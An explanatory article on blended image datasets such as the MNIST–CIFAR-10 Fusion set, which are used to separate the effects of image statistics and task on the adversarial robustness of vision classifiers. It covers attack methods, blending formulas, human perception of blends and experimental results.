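# Blended Image Sets as Tests of Robustness in Vision Models

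## Why mix two image datasets?

A blended image set contains artificial images that each combine pictures from two sources, usually two existing datasets. For example, an image might show a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a truck. Researchers build these sets to find out which properties of images make a vision model accurate or easy to fool. This is often hard to learn by comparing ordinary datasets, because they differ in too many ways at once.

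MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, are two of the most heavily used datasets in machine learning. Models trained on MNIST withstand deliberate tampering with their input far better than models trained on CIFAR-10. The images could be responsible, since they look nothing alike, but so could the task, since telling a 3 from an 8 is different from telling a cat from a dog. Both could also contribute. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) blended the two datasets to separate these explanations.

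### Classifiers and their datasets

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on a set of labelled images and then measure its accuracy on test images they held back. The accuracy is easiest to interpret when both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that the images were collected by the same process.

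MNIST was created to fix a mismatch between the training and test images in an earlier collection of handwritten digits. The US standards agency NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was harder to recognise. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database* how they mixed the two groups' digits so that each group supplied half of the training set and half of the test set, with no writer in both sets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit in the centre.

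CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 pixels square. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet, the other important dataset in this field, has more than 14 million hand-annotated images. Most models described as "ImageNet-trained" were trained on a subset with a thousand classes.

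MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in their low-level statistics, object content and task. Low-level statistics are properties that a program can measure without knowing what an image shows, such as brightness, contrast, colour and the strength of each spatial frequency. The last of these is roughly how much of the picture consists of broad, slow variation (a clear sky) and how much of fine detail (grass). Object content is what a person would say the image shows. Dimming a photograph of a truck changes its low-level statistics but not its object content. The task is the labelling that a model learns to predict, which is digit identity for MNIST and object class for CIFAR-10.

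### Adversarial perturbations

The tampering is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image computed to make a model misclassify it. Attackers usually work under a limit, ε, on how much any pixel may change. If 0 is black and 1 is white, ε = 0.1 lets a pixel of 0.6 take any value from 0.5 to 0.7.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way of computing such a change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

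x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters of the network, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, one of Goodfellow's networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST test images.

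Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured a single MNIST network's accuracy as 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their hardest version of PGD.

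Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. Their example was a simple linear unit, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and ε = 0.1, the sum rises by 78.4 times the average weight size, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so by this argument the same ε should have about four times the effect.

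### A gap with too many explanations

The MNIST network that reached 89.3% accuracy under PGD had gone through adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training images and teach the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the same way, and it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. The MNIST network did far better under attack even though the changes to its images were nearly ten times as large (ε = 0.3, compared with 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10).

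The two networks had different architectures, which makes the datasets harder to compare. To remove that difference, Kunhardt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels and trained identical networks from identical starting weights on each dataset, without adversarial training. They then attacked all the networks with FGSM at the same values of ε, from 0 to 0.3. The MNIST models were still more robust in all three architectures, except for one after its first pass through the training data.

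Comparing MNIST with a dataset of photographs changes both the pixels and the task, so a difference in robustness can't be attributed to either one. Both explanations are plausible. MNIST images are close to binary, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink". If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, an attacker who could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 could lower ink only to 0.7 and raise blank paper only to 0.3, so rounding would recover the original digit. Rounding would not protect a photograph, since ε = 0.1 is enough to swap the values of neighbouring pixels at 0.45 and 0.55. The task could also matter, because each digit has a fairly fixed shape, whereas "dog" covers many breeds, poses and backgrounds, and a model may need to rely on subtler evidence to recognise one.

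Image size is another possible explanation for the gap, given the linear argument above. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, which produced images of 3,136 numbers, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image has. CIFAR-10 models remained vastly easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, so size cannot account for the gap. Size does seem to matter in other settings. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments on image sets built to isolate resolution. On one of them, the average squared change in a successful attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400.

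Another possible explanation is the amount of training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), robustly trained MNIST models were about as robust on test images as on training images, while CIFAR-10 models lost much of their robustness on test images. The paper suggests that CIFAR-10 may be too small for a standard network to learn robustly from. That may well be right, but the two datasets are similar in size, so something else about CIFAR-10 must make it need more data.

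One way to attack the confound is to change the pixels and keep the task. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, did this by "saturating" CIFAR-10, pushing each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 16 a pixel of 0.6 moves to about 0.91, and a person can still recognise the object. Ding and colleagues adversarially trained new models on the altered images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% at p = 16, while their accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Smoothing the hard edges of MNIST digits, by contrast, made robustness harder to achieve.

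Very slight differences in the pixels can change how robust a network can be proven to be. MNIST is not quite binary, because shrinking the original scans left grey fringes on the strokes. When Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white, they could train a network with a mathematical guarantee that its error rate would be at most 3.00% under attacks within the limit. On ordinary MNIST, the same method could only guarantee an error rate of at most 37.70%.

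So changing the pixels alone can change robustness a lot. Testing whether the task can have as large an effect requires changing the task while keeping the pixels fixed. Neither dataset allows this, because neither has images labeled with both a digit and an object such as a truck.

### One picture, two labels

A blended image avoids this problem. For example, a 7 from MNIST can be enlarged to the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, and the two images averaged pixel by pixel. Where the truck has a value of 0.4, the result is 0.7 under a stroke of the digit (value 1) and 0.2 under the digit's background (value 0). A person sees a pale 7 across a darkened truck and can name either.

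A researcher can train two networks on the same blended images, one to name the digit ("7") and the other to name the object ("truck"). Because the images are identical, whole-image properties such as brightness, contrast, colour and spatial frequencies cannot explain any difference in the networks' robustness. A researcher can also keep the task fixed and change the images, by comparing a network that reads digits in blended images with one that reads digits in plain MNIST.

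### Three designs

What a researcher can learn from a blended set depends on how the source images (the two images in each blend) are paired and on whether the model saw blends in training. Three designs are common, and each suits a different question.

Kunhardt and colleagues paired digits and objects at random to make the Fusion dataset, and trained each network to classify one or the other. A 7 is no more likely to appear on a truck than on a frog, so reading the digit doesn't help a network identify the object. The researchers also reshuffled both source datasets before every pass through the training data, so the same combination almost never appeared twice in a network's training. No two networks therefore trained on exactly the same images, but the image statistics matched closely and the test images were identical. This design tests whether the task affects a trained model when the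 image statistics stay the same. In the Fusion experiment it did, and digit models were generally more robust.

Correlated pairing tests which of two cues, or image properties that predict the label, a model uses when either would be enough. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a set called Textured shiftMNIST, in which each digit class has its own type of background texture during training. A network can then get the right answer from the digit, the texture, or some mixture of the two. At test time, the experimenters pair digits with textures at random, but the digit remains the correct answer. A network that learned to rely on texture then fails, as standard networks in this experiment mostly did.

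Kunhardt and colleagues describe their Fusion images as similar to Textured shiftMNIST, and they do look alike, since both put a digit over a busy background. But the two experiments pair digits with backgrounds differently. In Fusion the pairing is independent, so only one of the two predicts the label, and the experiment can't show which cue a model prefers. In Textured shiftMNIST the pairing is correlated, so a model can use either cue, but the training set no longer separates the digit task from the background task because the same labels fit both.

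In the remaining design, the model never trains on blends. The researcher takes a network trained on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and shows it conflict images, in which two cues point to different classes. One example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An answer of "cat" suggests that the network gave more weight to shape than to texture, and "elephant" suggests the opposite. Shape and texture nearly always agree in photographs, so accuracy on photographs reveals little about which one the network relies on. Researchers can therefore use conflict images to study what an existing model has already learned, and independent or correlated pairing to study what a model learns from the blended set itself. However, a network trained only on photographs has never seen conflict images, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on photographs.

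The word "natural" has different meanings in this literature. Kunhardt and colleagues define natural images as those "representative of the real world", and they include MNIST along with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They exclude only their Fusion images. Researchers who study natural distribution shift look at how models perform when training and test images differ because of how real photographs were collected, and they use the word more narrowly. They would not normally count a scanned digit that has been shrunk to a standard size and centred on an empty background. A result about "natural image distributions" in the Fusion paper is therefore a result about MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 thumbnails, and it does not necessarily extend to photographs in general.

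## How are two images combined, and what survives?

Kunhardt and colleagues made each Fusion image by averaging a digit and a photograph pixel by pixel. Other researchers add the two images, subtract one from the other, paste one over the other, or put them side by side. The method determines how much of each source image a model can still use and changes the low-level statistics of the result.

In the formulas below, M is the value of a pixel in the digit image, C is the value of the same pixel in the photograph, and F is its value in the blended image. M and C run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a colour photograph, each formula applies to the red, green and blue channels separately.

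### Averaging

An α-blend is a weighted average of the two images:

F = αM + (1 − α)C

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the Fusion dataset uses α = 0.5. Every pixel mixes both source images.

Suppose a stroke of the digit (M = 1) crosses two photograph pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6. At α = 0.5, they become 0.7 and 0.8. Two pixels with the same values beside the stroke (M = 0) become 0.2 and 0.3. Blending halves the difference between stroke and background from 1 to 0.5, and the difference between the two photograph pixels from 0.2 to 0.1. The first difference is still five times the second, but both are half as large relative to any given ε. This reduction alone may lower measured robustness.

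A single value of F doesn't determine both the digit value M and the photograph value C, since there is one equation and two unknowns. With one source image, the other can be calculated exactly, for example C = (F − αM)/(1 − α). Both can be largely recovered even without a source image, because the digits are nearly black and white. At α = 0.5, a pixel off the stroke equals C/2 and can't exceed 0.5, while a pixel on the stroke equals 0.5 + C/2 and can't fall below 0.5. A program can therefore recover a purely black-and-white digit by thresholding the blend at 0.5, then subtract it to recover the photograph. Very little is lost in a Fusion image, apart from some ambiguity at the grey edges of the strokes.

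This stops working when α is smaller. At α = 0.3, pixels off the stroke range from 0 to 0.7 and pixels on it from 0.3 to 1, so a value of 0.5 could belong to either. It also fails for a blend of two photographs at any weight. Averaged images look like washed-out double exposures in which objects appear transparent.

### Adding and subtracting

Adding the two images keeps the photograph at full contrast wherever the digit image is black. The sum can exceed 1, however, and clipping sets any such value back to 1:

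F = min(1, M + C)

Every pixel under a stroke of the digit becomes 1, so the photograph is lost there. The digit can also disappear against a white sky, because the step at its edge is only 1 − C, where C is the photograph's pixel value, and C is close to 1 in a white sky. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs by summation, with nine copies of one digit at fixed places on each photograph. *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding* (2021) instead used the larger of the two values at each pixel, on the grounds that MNIST digits tend to saturate every colour channel anyway. Each blend in that set has a 28 × 28 digit at one of eight positions on a 64 × 64 photograph, so most of the photograph is untouched.

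Taking the absolute difference has a stranger effect:

F = |M − C|

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) used this formula to make MNIST-M, which combines MNIST digits with random patches of colour photographs from the BSDS500 collection. The paper is about domain adaptation, which means training a model on labelled images of one kind so that it works on unlabelled images of another kind. The photograph is unchanged outside the digit's strokes. Inside them, C becomes 1 − C, which turns the photograph into a negative. The digit therefore looks light on a dark background and dark on a light one, and it vanishes over mid-grey, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

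A solid stroke inverts the photograph's pixels without destroying them, because anyone who knows where the strokes are can invert them back. But a single pixel's value doesn't show whether it lies on a stroke. A value of 0.4 could be an ordinary photograph pixel of 0.4 or an inverted one of 0.6, so a model has to find the digit from edges and from how the pattern reverses across them.

Ganin and Lempitsky judged the MNIST-M digits only slightly harder for people to read than the originals. A network trained on plain MNIST classified 57.49% of MNIST-M images correctly, while one trained on MNIST-M reached 98.91%. The digits therefore remain readable to a network after blending, and the first network's failure must come from what it learned on plain MNIST. The comparison can't show which change lowered its accuracy most, since MNIST-M adds colour, texture and reversed strokes together. *Associative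 Domain Adaptation* (2017) addressed the reversed strokes by randomly inverting MNIST digits during training, because the originals are always white on black.

MNIST-M has digit labels only. Unlike Fusion, it can't support a comparison between two tasks on the same images.

### Pasting with a mask

A mask is a map of the pixels that belong to an object. If A is the mask's value at a pixel and O is the object's own pixel value, then:

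F = A·O + (1 − A)·C

This is an α-blend whose weight varies from pixel to pixel. Where A = 1 the object hides the photograph, and where A = 0 the photograph is unchanged. A hard-edged mask has only these two values, so no pixel mixes the two sources. The object stays intact, and the part of the photograph behind it can't be recovered.

A mask also lets the researcher choose an object's shape and colour separately. *Generative Text Modelling and Language-Guided Visual Attention for Deciphering Palimpsests* (2026) did this to imitate old manuscripts whose original writing lies under later text. It used the grey level of each MNIST digit as the mask, filled the digit with a random dark ink (between 0 and 50 out of 255), and placed it on parchment-coloured noise. Researchers also use masks to move photographed objects onto new backgrounds. The objects then typically look cut out, with an abrupt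 outline and lighting or sharpness that doesn't fit the scene. If these flaws are more common in one class than another, a model can learn to use them as a cue.

A clipped sum, a maximum and a white digit pasted through a mask all give the same picture if the digit is purely black and white. If the digit's strokes have grey edges, the methods differ only at those edges. The table shows what each method does to a photograph pixel with a value of 0.4.

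| Method | Formula | Beside the stroke (M = 0) | Grey edge (M = 0.5) | On the stroke (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-blend, α = 0.5 | 0.5M + 0.5C | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Clipped sum | min(1, M + C) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Maximum | max(M, C) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White digit through a mask | M + (1 − M)C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Absolute difference | abs(M − C) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The value of 0.1 in the last row is an artefact. As the digit fades from white to black across its edge, it passes through the photograph's value, where the difference is zero, and this leaves a thin dark line around the stroke. The line can also be tinted, because the three colour channels reach zero at slightly different places.

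### Side by side

Concatenation avoids overlap by making the picture larger. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph to make an image 64 pixels high and 32 wide. Their set has two classes, a zero above an automobile and a one above a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are correlated. Cropping recovers both source images perfectly. The artefacts are a straight seam across the middle and a fixed layout, which allows a model to ignore one source by ignoring half of the picture. A model can't do this with an α-blend, because the two images overlap.

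Overlap may not always make learning harder. Chen and colleagues placed up to 16 MNIST digits on a large canvas, either at random, so that some overlapped, or each in its own grid cell. They then tested how well the trained networks' features served to classify a single digit. With 16 digits per canvas, a network trained without labels reached 96.4% accuracy after random placement and 98.3% after grid placement, as expected if overlap hurts. A network trained with labels did better after random placement, reaching 98.3%, compared with 92.4% after grid placement.

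### The statistics of an α-blend

The case for the Fusion dataset rests on its low-level statistics, and most of these follow directly from the formula. Let M, C and F now stand for whole images, treated as lists of pixel values, with M and C drawn at random from their datasets. Write μ for a dataset's mean image. The mean blend is the weighted mean of the two mean images:

μ_F = αμ_M + (1 − α)μ_C

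The covariance matrix Σ records how much each pixel varies across a dataset and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Subtracting the means gives

F − μ_F = α(M − μ_M) + (1 − α)(C − μ_C)

Multiplying this out produces one term for the digits, one for the photographs, and cross terms for how digits and photographs vary together. Under independent pairing the cross terms are zero, which leaves

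Σ_F = α²Σ_M + (1 − α)²Σ_C

The weights are squared, so at α = 0.5 each source contributes a quarter of its original variance. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) gives the red channel of CIFAR-10 a mean of 0.491 and a standard deviation of 0.247. At half weight, the photograph's contribution to the red channel of a Fusion image has a mean of about 0.246 and a standard deviation of about 0.124. If the pairing were correlated, the cross terms would generally remain, and the covariance would depend on which classes the researcher matched.

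The power spectrum measures the strength of each spatial frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into its frequencies, and the transform of a blend is the weighted sum of the two transforms. The power at a frequency is the squared size of the transform there. Marking transforms with a hat and averaging over independently paired images (E stands for the average), the power at each frequency is

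E|F̂|² = α²E|M̂|² + (1 − α)²E|Ĉ|² + 2α(1 − α)·Re(μ̂_M · μ̂_C*)

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and Re takes the real part. The first two terms are the spectra of the sources, multiplied by their squared weights. The last term depends only on the two mean images. Thousands of centred digits average to a soft blob, and thousands of varied photographs average to a nearly uniform blur, so this term matters mainly at the lowest frequencies. In a single blend, a digit and a photograph can reinforce or cancel each other at any frequency, and these effects disappear only in the average.

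Blending also changes the histogram of pixel values. Multiplying an image by α squeezes its histogram towards zero. Adding two independent quantities convolves their histograms, so every value of one combines with every value of the other in proportion to how common they are. For example, blending a photograph with a black-and-white digit at α = 0.5 produces two half-width copies of the photograph's histogram, one between 0 and 0.5 for pixels off the stroke and one between 0.5 and 1 for pixels on it. The convolution is exact at each pixel position but only approximate for the whole image, because strokes cluster in the centre and photographs also differ between centre and edge.

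A Fusion image matches neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10. Digit reading in Fusion differs from digit reading in plain MNIST in both the digit's contrast and its background. The two Fusion tasks are matched on the whole image, but not on the digit and the object separately.

### Preparing the source images

Kunhardt and colleagues enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 instead of shrinking the photographs, reasoning that digits contain little fine detail, so resizing would damage them less. Enlarging by copying the nearest pixel keeps the original pixel values but duplicates four rows and four columns, so only some strokes thicken. Bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, gives smoother strokes with more grey along their edges.

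Shah and colleagues avoided both problems by adding a black border to the digit. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) altered the grass backgrounds instead of the digits. It turned photographs grey, resized them to 100 × 100 pixels and cropped out 28 × 28 patches.

In preliminary tests, Kunhardt and colleagues found the enlarged three-channel digits slightly less robust than the originals. They considered the difference insignificant compared with their main results and couldn't be sure of its cause, because the two versions needed different architectures. But Ding and colleagues' experiment with rounded digits showed that small changes in grey edges can be harmful.

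Copying a grey digit into the red, green and blue channels has a less obvious effect. The digit adds the same amount to all three, so it drops out when one channel is subtracted from another:

F_red − F_green = (1 − α)(C_red − C_green)

The colour differences in a Fusion image thus come entirely from the photograph. A network learning to recognise objects can use these differences, which the digit does not affect, although they are weak when the photograph is greyish. There is no equally simple way for a network learning to recognise digits to subtract the photograph.

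Many researchers normalise colour before training by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Kunhardt and colleagues left this step out to preserve the original distributions. If they had normalised only the photographs before blending, the red channel would have run from about −2 to 2, a range four times as wide as the digit's, and an equal average would have given the photograph much more weight. Normalising after blending keeps the balance between the sources. In either case, ε needs converting to the new scale, since a change of 0.1 in a red pixel becomes a change of about 0.4.

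The researchers drew new pairs for every batch (the small group of images that a network processes between updates), so a network couldn't memorise that a particular frog always comes with a 7. The 60,000 digits and 50,000 photographs can form three billion pairs. The longest training runs made 300 passes through the data, so a network processed at most 18 million blends, or 0.6% of the possible pairs.

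### Do people see both images?

People who briefly see an equal blend of two images usually name only one of them. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) averaged pairs of ImageNet photographs at equal weight and showed each blend for a tenth of a second to online participants, who then typed what they had seen. Participants named only one image in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0%, and neither in 23.2%. A network trained on ordinary photographs behaved somewhat similarly. Its five highest-ranked labels matched only one image in 76.5% of cases and both in 17.4%.

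Every blend in this experiment had α = 0.5, so α alone can't explain which image people saw. The best single predictor was the gradient, a measure of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. It correctly predicted the image people reported in 74.0% of cases, while average brightness did not help predict it.

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) gave people more time in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, which tested whether people agree with the labels that mixup produces. Mixup is a training method that α-blends two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label "70% cat, 30% ship". The researchers told 81 participants which two CIFAR-10 classes each image contained and asked them to estimate the proportions.

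People's median estimate of each image's share was about right for equal blends, but over the whole range the estimates followed a rough S-curve instead of a straight line. Estimates for individual blends could be far off. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of an automobile and a bird to be 87% automobile. They were least confident about equal blends, with an average confidence of 0.63, compared with 0.79 when one image had 90% of the weight.

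In a small follow-up, eight participants labelled blends without being told the classes. On average, 38.3% of the probability in their labels went to classes that weren't in the blend. Part of that may come from the scoring procedure, which gave some probability to any class a participant had not ruled out. The images are also tiny and blurry even before blending. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people can see both source images in a blend.

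Research on transparent surfaces gives another reason why perceived strength differs from α. The psychologist Fabio Metelli's classic model has the same form as an α-blend, with one image as the background and the other as a film in front of it. *Perceiving gloss through transparency* (Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, a film's apparent transparency also depended on average brightness, which the model doesn't predict. Relative contrast, the difference between the lightest and darkest values divided by their sum, fitted people's judgements better.

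In the worked example above, relative contrast is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 beside the stroke and 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.07 on it. The photograph should therefore look much fainter through the digit than around it, although α is the same in both places. These figures are only a guide, since ordinary screens don't emit light in proportion to pixel values.

Gruber et al. and Collins et al. both blended photographs with other photographs. Digits have simple, familiar shapes and sharp edges, so the gradient result suggests that people who glance at a Fusion image would usually notice the digit first.

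## What did the MNIST and CIFAR-10 Fusion experiment find?

Networks that read the digit in a Fusion image kept much more of their accuracy under attack than networks that named the object in it. Kunhardt and colleagues concluded that the task affects robustness, and that the image distribution does too, because networks trained on Fusion images were less robust than networks that did the same task on plain MNIST or CIFAR-10.

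### The networks and the attack

The researchers compared four conditions, each with ten classes: digits in MNIST, objects in CIFAR-10, digits in Fusion images, and objects in Fusion images. In each condition, they trained 20 networks of each of three architectures, for a total of 240.

LeNet, built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes, is a small convolutional network, which means it detects the same local patterns all over an image. ResNet50 is also convolutional but much deeper, with 50 layers. The third architecture has no convolutions, only a single hidden layer of 7,500 units, each connected to all 3,072 numbers in the image. The researchers chose this size, about 23 million connections, to roughly match ResNet50's parameter count. They used only one hidden layer because stacked layers favour building complex features from simpler ones, and they wanted one architecture without that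 tendency.

The researchers reused the same 20 sets of random starting weights across the datasets, so that differences in starting weights could not favour one dataset. For each architecture, they kept the training settings the same in every condition. LeNet and the one-hidden-layer network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), and ResNet50 trained for 125 because it reached high accuracy sooner. Each batch held 125 images, which divides evenly into both 50,000 and 60,000, so batches of photographs and digits lined up for blending. The researchers left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips), which, like adversarial training, could have altered robustness by itself.

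They then attacked each network with FGSM at nine values of ε: every multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 0.3, plus 0.0125 and 0.025. They stopped at 0.3 because many undefended classifiers struggle with attacks of that size. They counted any wrong label as a successful attack. They repeated the attacks at six points in training, from the end of the first epoch to the end of the last, to test whether the results depended on how long a network had trained.

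### The robustness score

The nine accuracies trace a curve, f(ε), that usually falls as ε grows. Kunhardt and colleagues turned each curve into one number, the robustness score R:

R = [1 / (f(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀))] · ∫ f(ε) dε, with the integral running from ε₀ to ε₁

The experiments use ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 0.3. Dividing the integral by the width of this interval gives the network's average accuracy over it. Dividing again by f(ε₀), the accuracy on unperturbed images, gives the share of its original accuracy that the network keeps on average. A network whose accuracy never changes has R = 1, and one that the attack defeats almost immediately has R close to 0. R − 1 is the average relative change in accuracy, so a network with R = 0.3 loses an average of 70% of its original accuracy.

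The trapezoid rule estimates the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Here are two invented networks, measured at only four values of ε:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Network B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

For network A, the average heights of the three strips are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. Each strip is 0.1 wide, so the area is 0.1 × (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.105. Dividing by the total width, 0.3, gives an average accuracy of 0.35, and dividing that by A's accuracy on unperturbed images, 0.80, gives R = 0.4375. Network B has a higher average accuracy, 0.4375, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is 1, so its R is also 0.4375. Both networks lose half of their remaining accuracy at each step, so B's average is higher only because its accuracy on unperturbed images is higher.

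This is why the researchers divided by clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). Their ResNet50 networks reached about 99% on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10, so without the division the MNIST networks would have had an advantage. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) leaves out the division and proposes plain average accuracy over a range of ε, mainly to stop people from comparing defences at a single ε, which is often the one the developers used in training. By that measure network B beats network A. Plain average accuracy is probably the better guide for someone choosing a classifier, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. R is better suited to measuring how much damage the attack itself does.

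Dividing by clean accuracy makes little difference to the comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final ResNet50 scores, R, are 0.57 for MNIST and 0.14 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying them by the approximate clean accuracies gives average accuracies of about 0.57 and 0.11, so the division slightly narrows the gap.

Oddly, a network that outputs "7" for every image gets a perfect R of 1, because it is right about 10% of the time at every ε. A network that loses all its accuracy at ε = 0.0125 and never recovers still gets about 0.021, because the first strip of the curve slopes down from its clean accuracy. Most of the interval also consists of fairly large perturbations, since the limit of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 falls about a tenth of the way along it.

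Kunhardt and colleagues point out that R can be compared only between datasets with the same guessing accuracy. Guessing gives 10% accuracy in all four of their conditions, but it would give 50% on a dataset with two classes, where an attacked network could keep a high score by luck. They also noticed that very strong perturbations can push accuracy back up towards the guessing level, as in some of their CIFAR-10 curves. They didn't intend R as a certificate of robustness, since it summarises one attack on one set of images.

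### The final scores

The table gives the average R of the 20 networks in each condition at the end of training.

| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fusion, digits | Fusion, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

The conditions rank in the same order by score for all three architectures: MNIST, Fusion digits, CIFAR-10, Fusion objects. Each network's scores varied little between runs. The largest standard deviation in the table is 0.040, for ResNet50 on MNIST, and those of the one-hidden-layer network are all below 0.001.

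The researchers tested the differences with Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within each group and doesn't assume equal spreads. At the conventional 5% significance level, which they used, a t-value of roughly 2 would be enough. The smallest difference they tested at the end of training, between LeNet on CIFAR-10 and LeNet on Fusion objects, has a t-value of about 4.9. These tests rule out luck in the starting weights and in the order of the training images, but they can't show whether another set of digits or photographs would give the same ranking, however many networks the researchers train.

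### Same images, different tasks

The two Fusion conditions differed only in their labels. The digit networks scored 2.7 times as high as the object networks with LeNet, 3.5 times with ResNet50 and 6.5 times with one hidden layer. If only the overall statistics of the images mattered, the scores should have been about equal.

The labels made a difference, but changing them changed several things about the task at once. A digit network and an object network need different parts of the picture, and those parts differ in contrast. The digit classes may also be easier to tell apart. Kunhardt and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, namely that digits depend heavily on shape and vary less in appearance than objects do.

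Some independent evidence suggests that difficulty affects robustness. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* also uses the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, but compares easy images with hard ones. Images that people recognise quickly were more robust to attack than those that take people several seconds. Defences also helped much more on the easy images. If CIFAR-10 thumbnails under a digit are hard images, that could account for part of the task effect. The Fusion experiment can't test this, because it doesn't compare easy and hard images within one task.

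### Same task, different images

For the second inference, the researchers kept the task fixed and changed the images. Digit networks scored about twice as high on MNIST as on Fusion images in every architecture: 2.2 times with LeNet, 1.9 times with ResNet50 and 2.1 times with one hidden layer. Object networks also scored higher on the plain photographs, but the ratios were smaller, at 1.1, 1.6 and 1.5 in the same order.

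The result for digits doesn't depend on dividing by clean accuracy, because the MNIST and Fusion digit networks had about the same clean accuracy (apart from ResNet50 after one epoch). The Fusion networks' accuracy fell faster as ε grew. It is a little surprising that the added image lowered robustness, since a network that reads digits over thousands of different photographs must learn to ignore the background, and this might also help it ignore an attacker's changes. The researchers had some hope of this when they added the second image.

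The researchers suggest that MNIST networks are more robust partly because MNIST images vary in fewer independent ways. The corners of a digit image are almost always black, and combining relatively few patterns reproduces most digits well, while CIFAR-10 photographs need many more. Blending a digit with a photograph adds the photograph's variation, so this explanation fits the drop in robustness from MNIST to Fusion digits. It can't explain the difference between the two Fusion tasks, because both use the same images.

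The digit's halved contrast is a simpler explanation for the digit result. Kunhardt and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, plain MNIST at half contrast.

### How much of the gap comes from the task?

With ResNet50, MNIST networks scored 0.433 higher than CIFAR-10 networks. On Fusion images, digit networks scored 0.212 higher than object networks. These results could suggest that the task accounts for about half of the original gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the images for the rest, but that division may not be sound.

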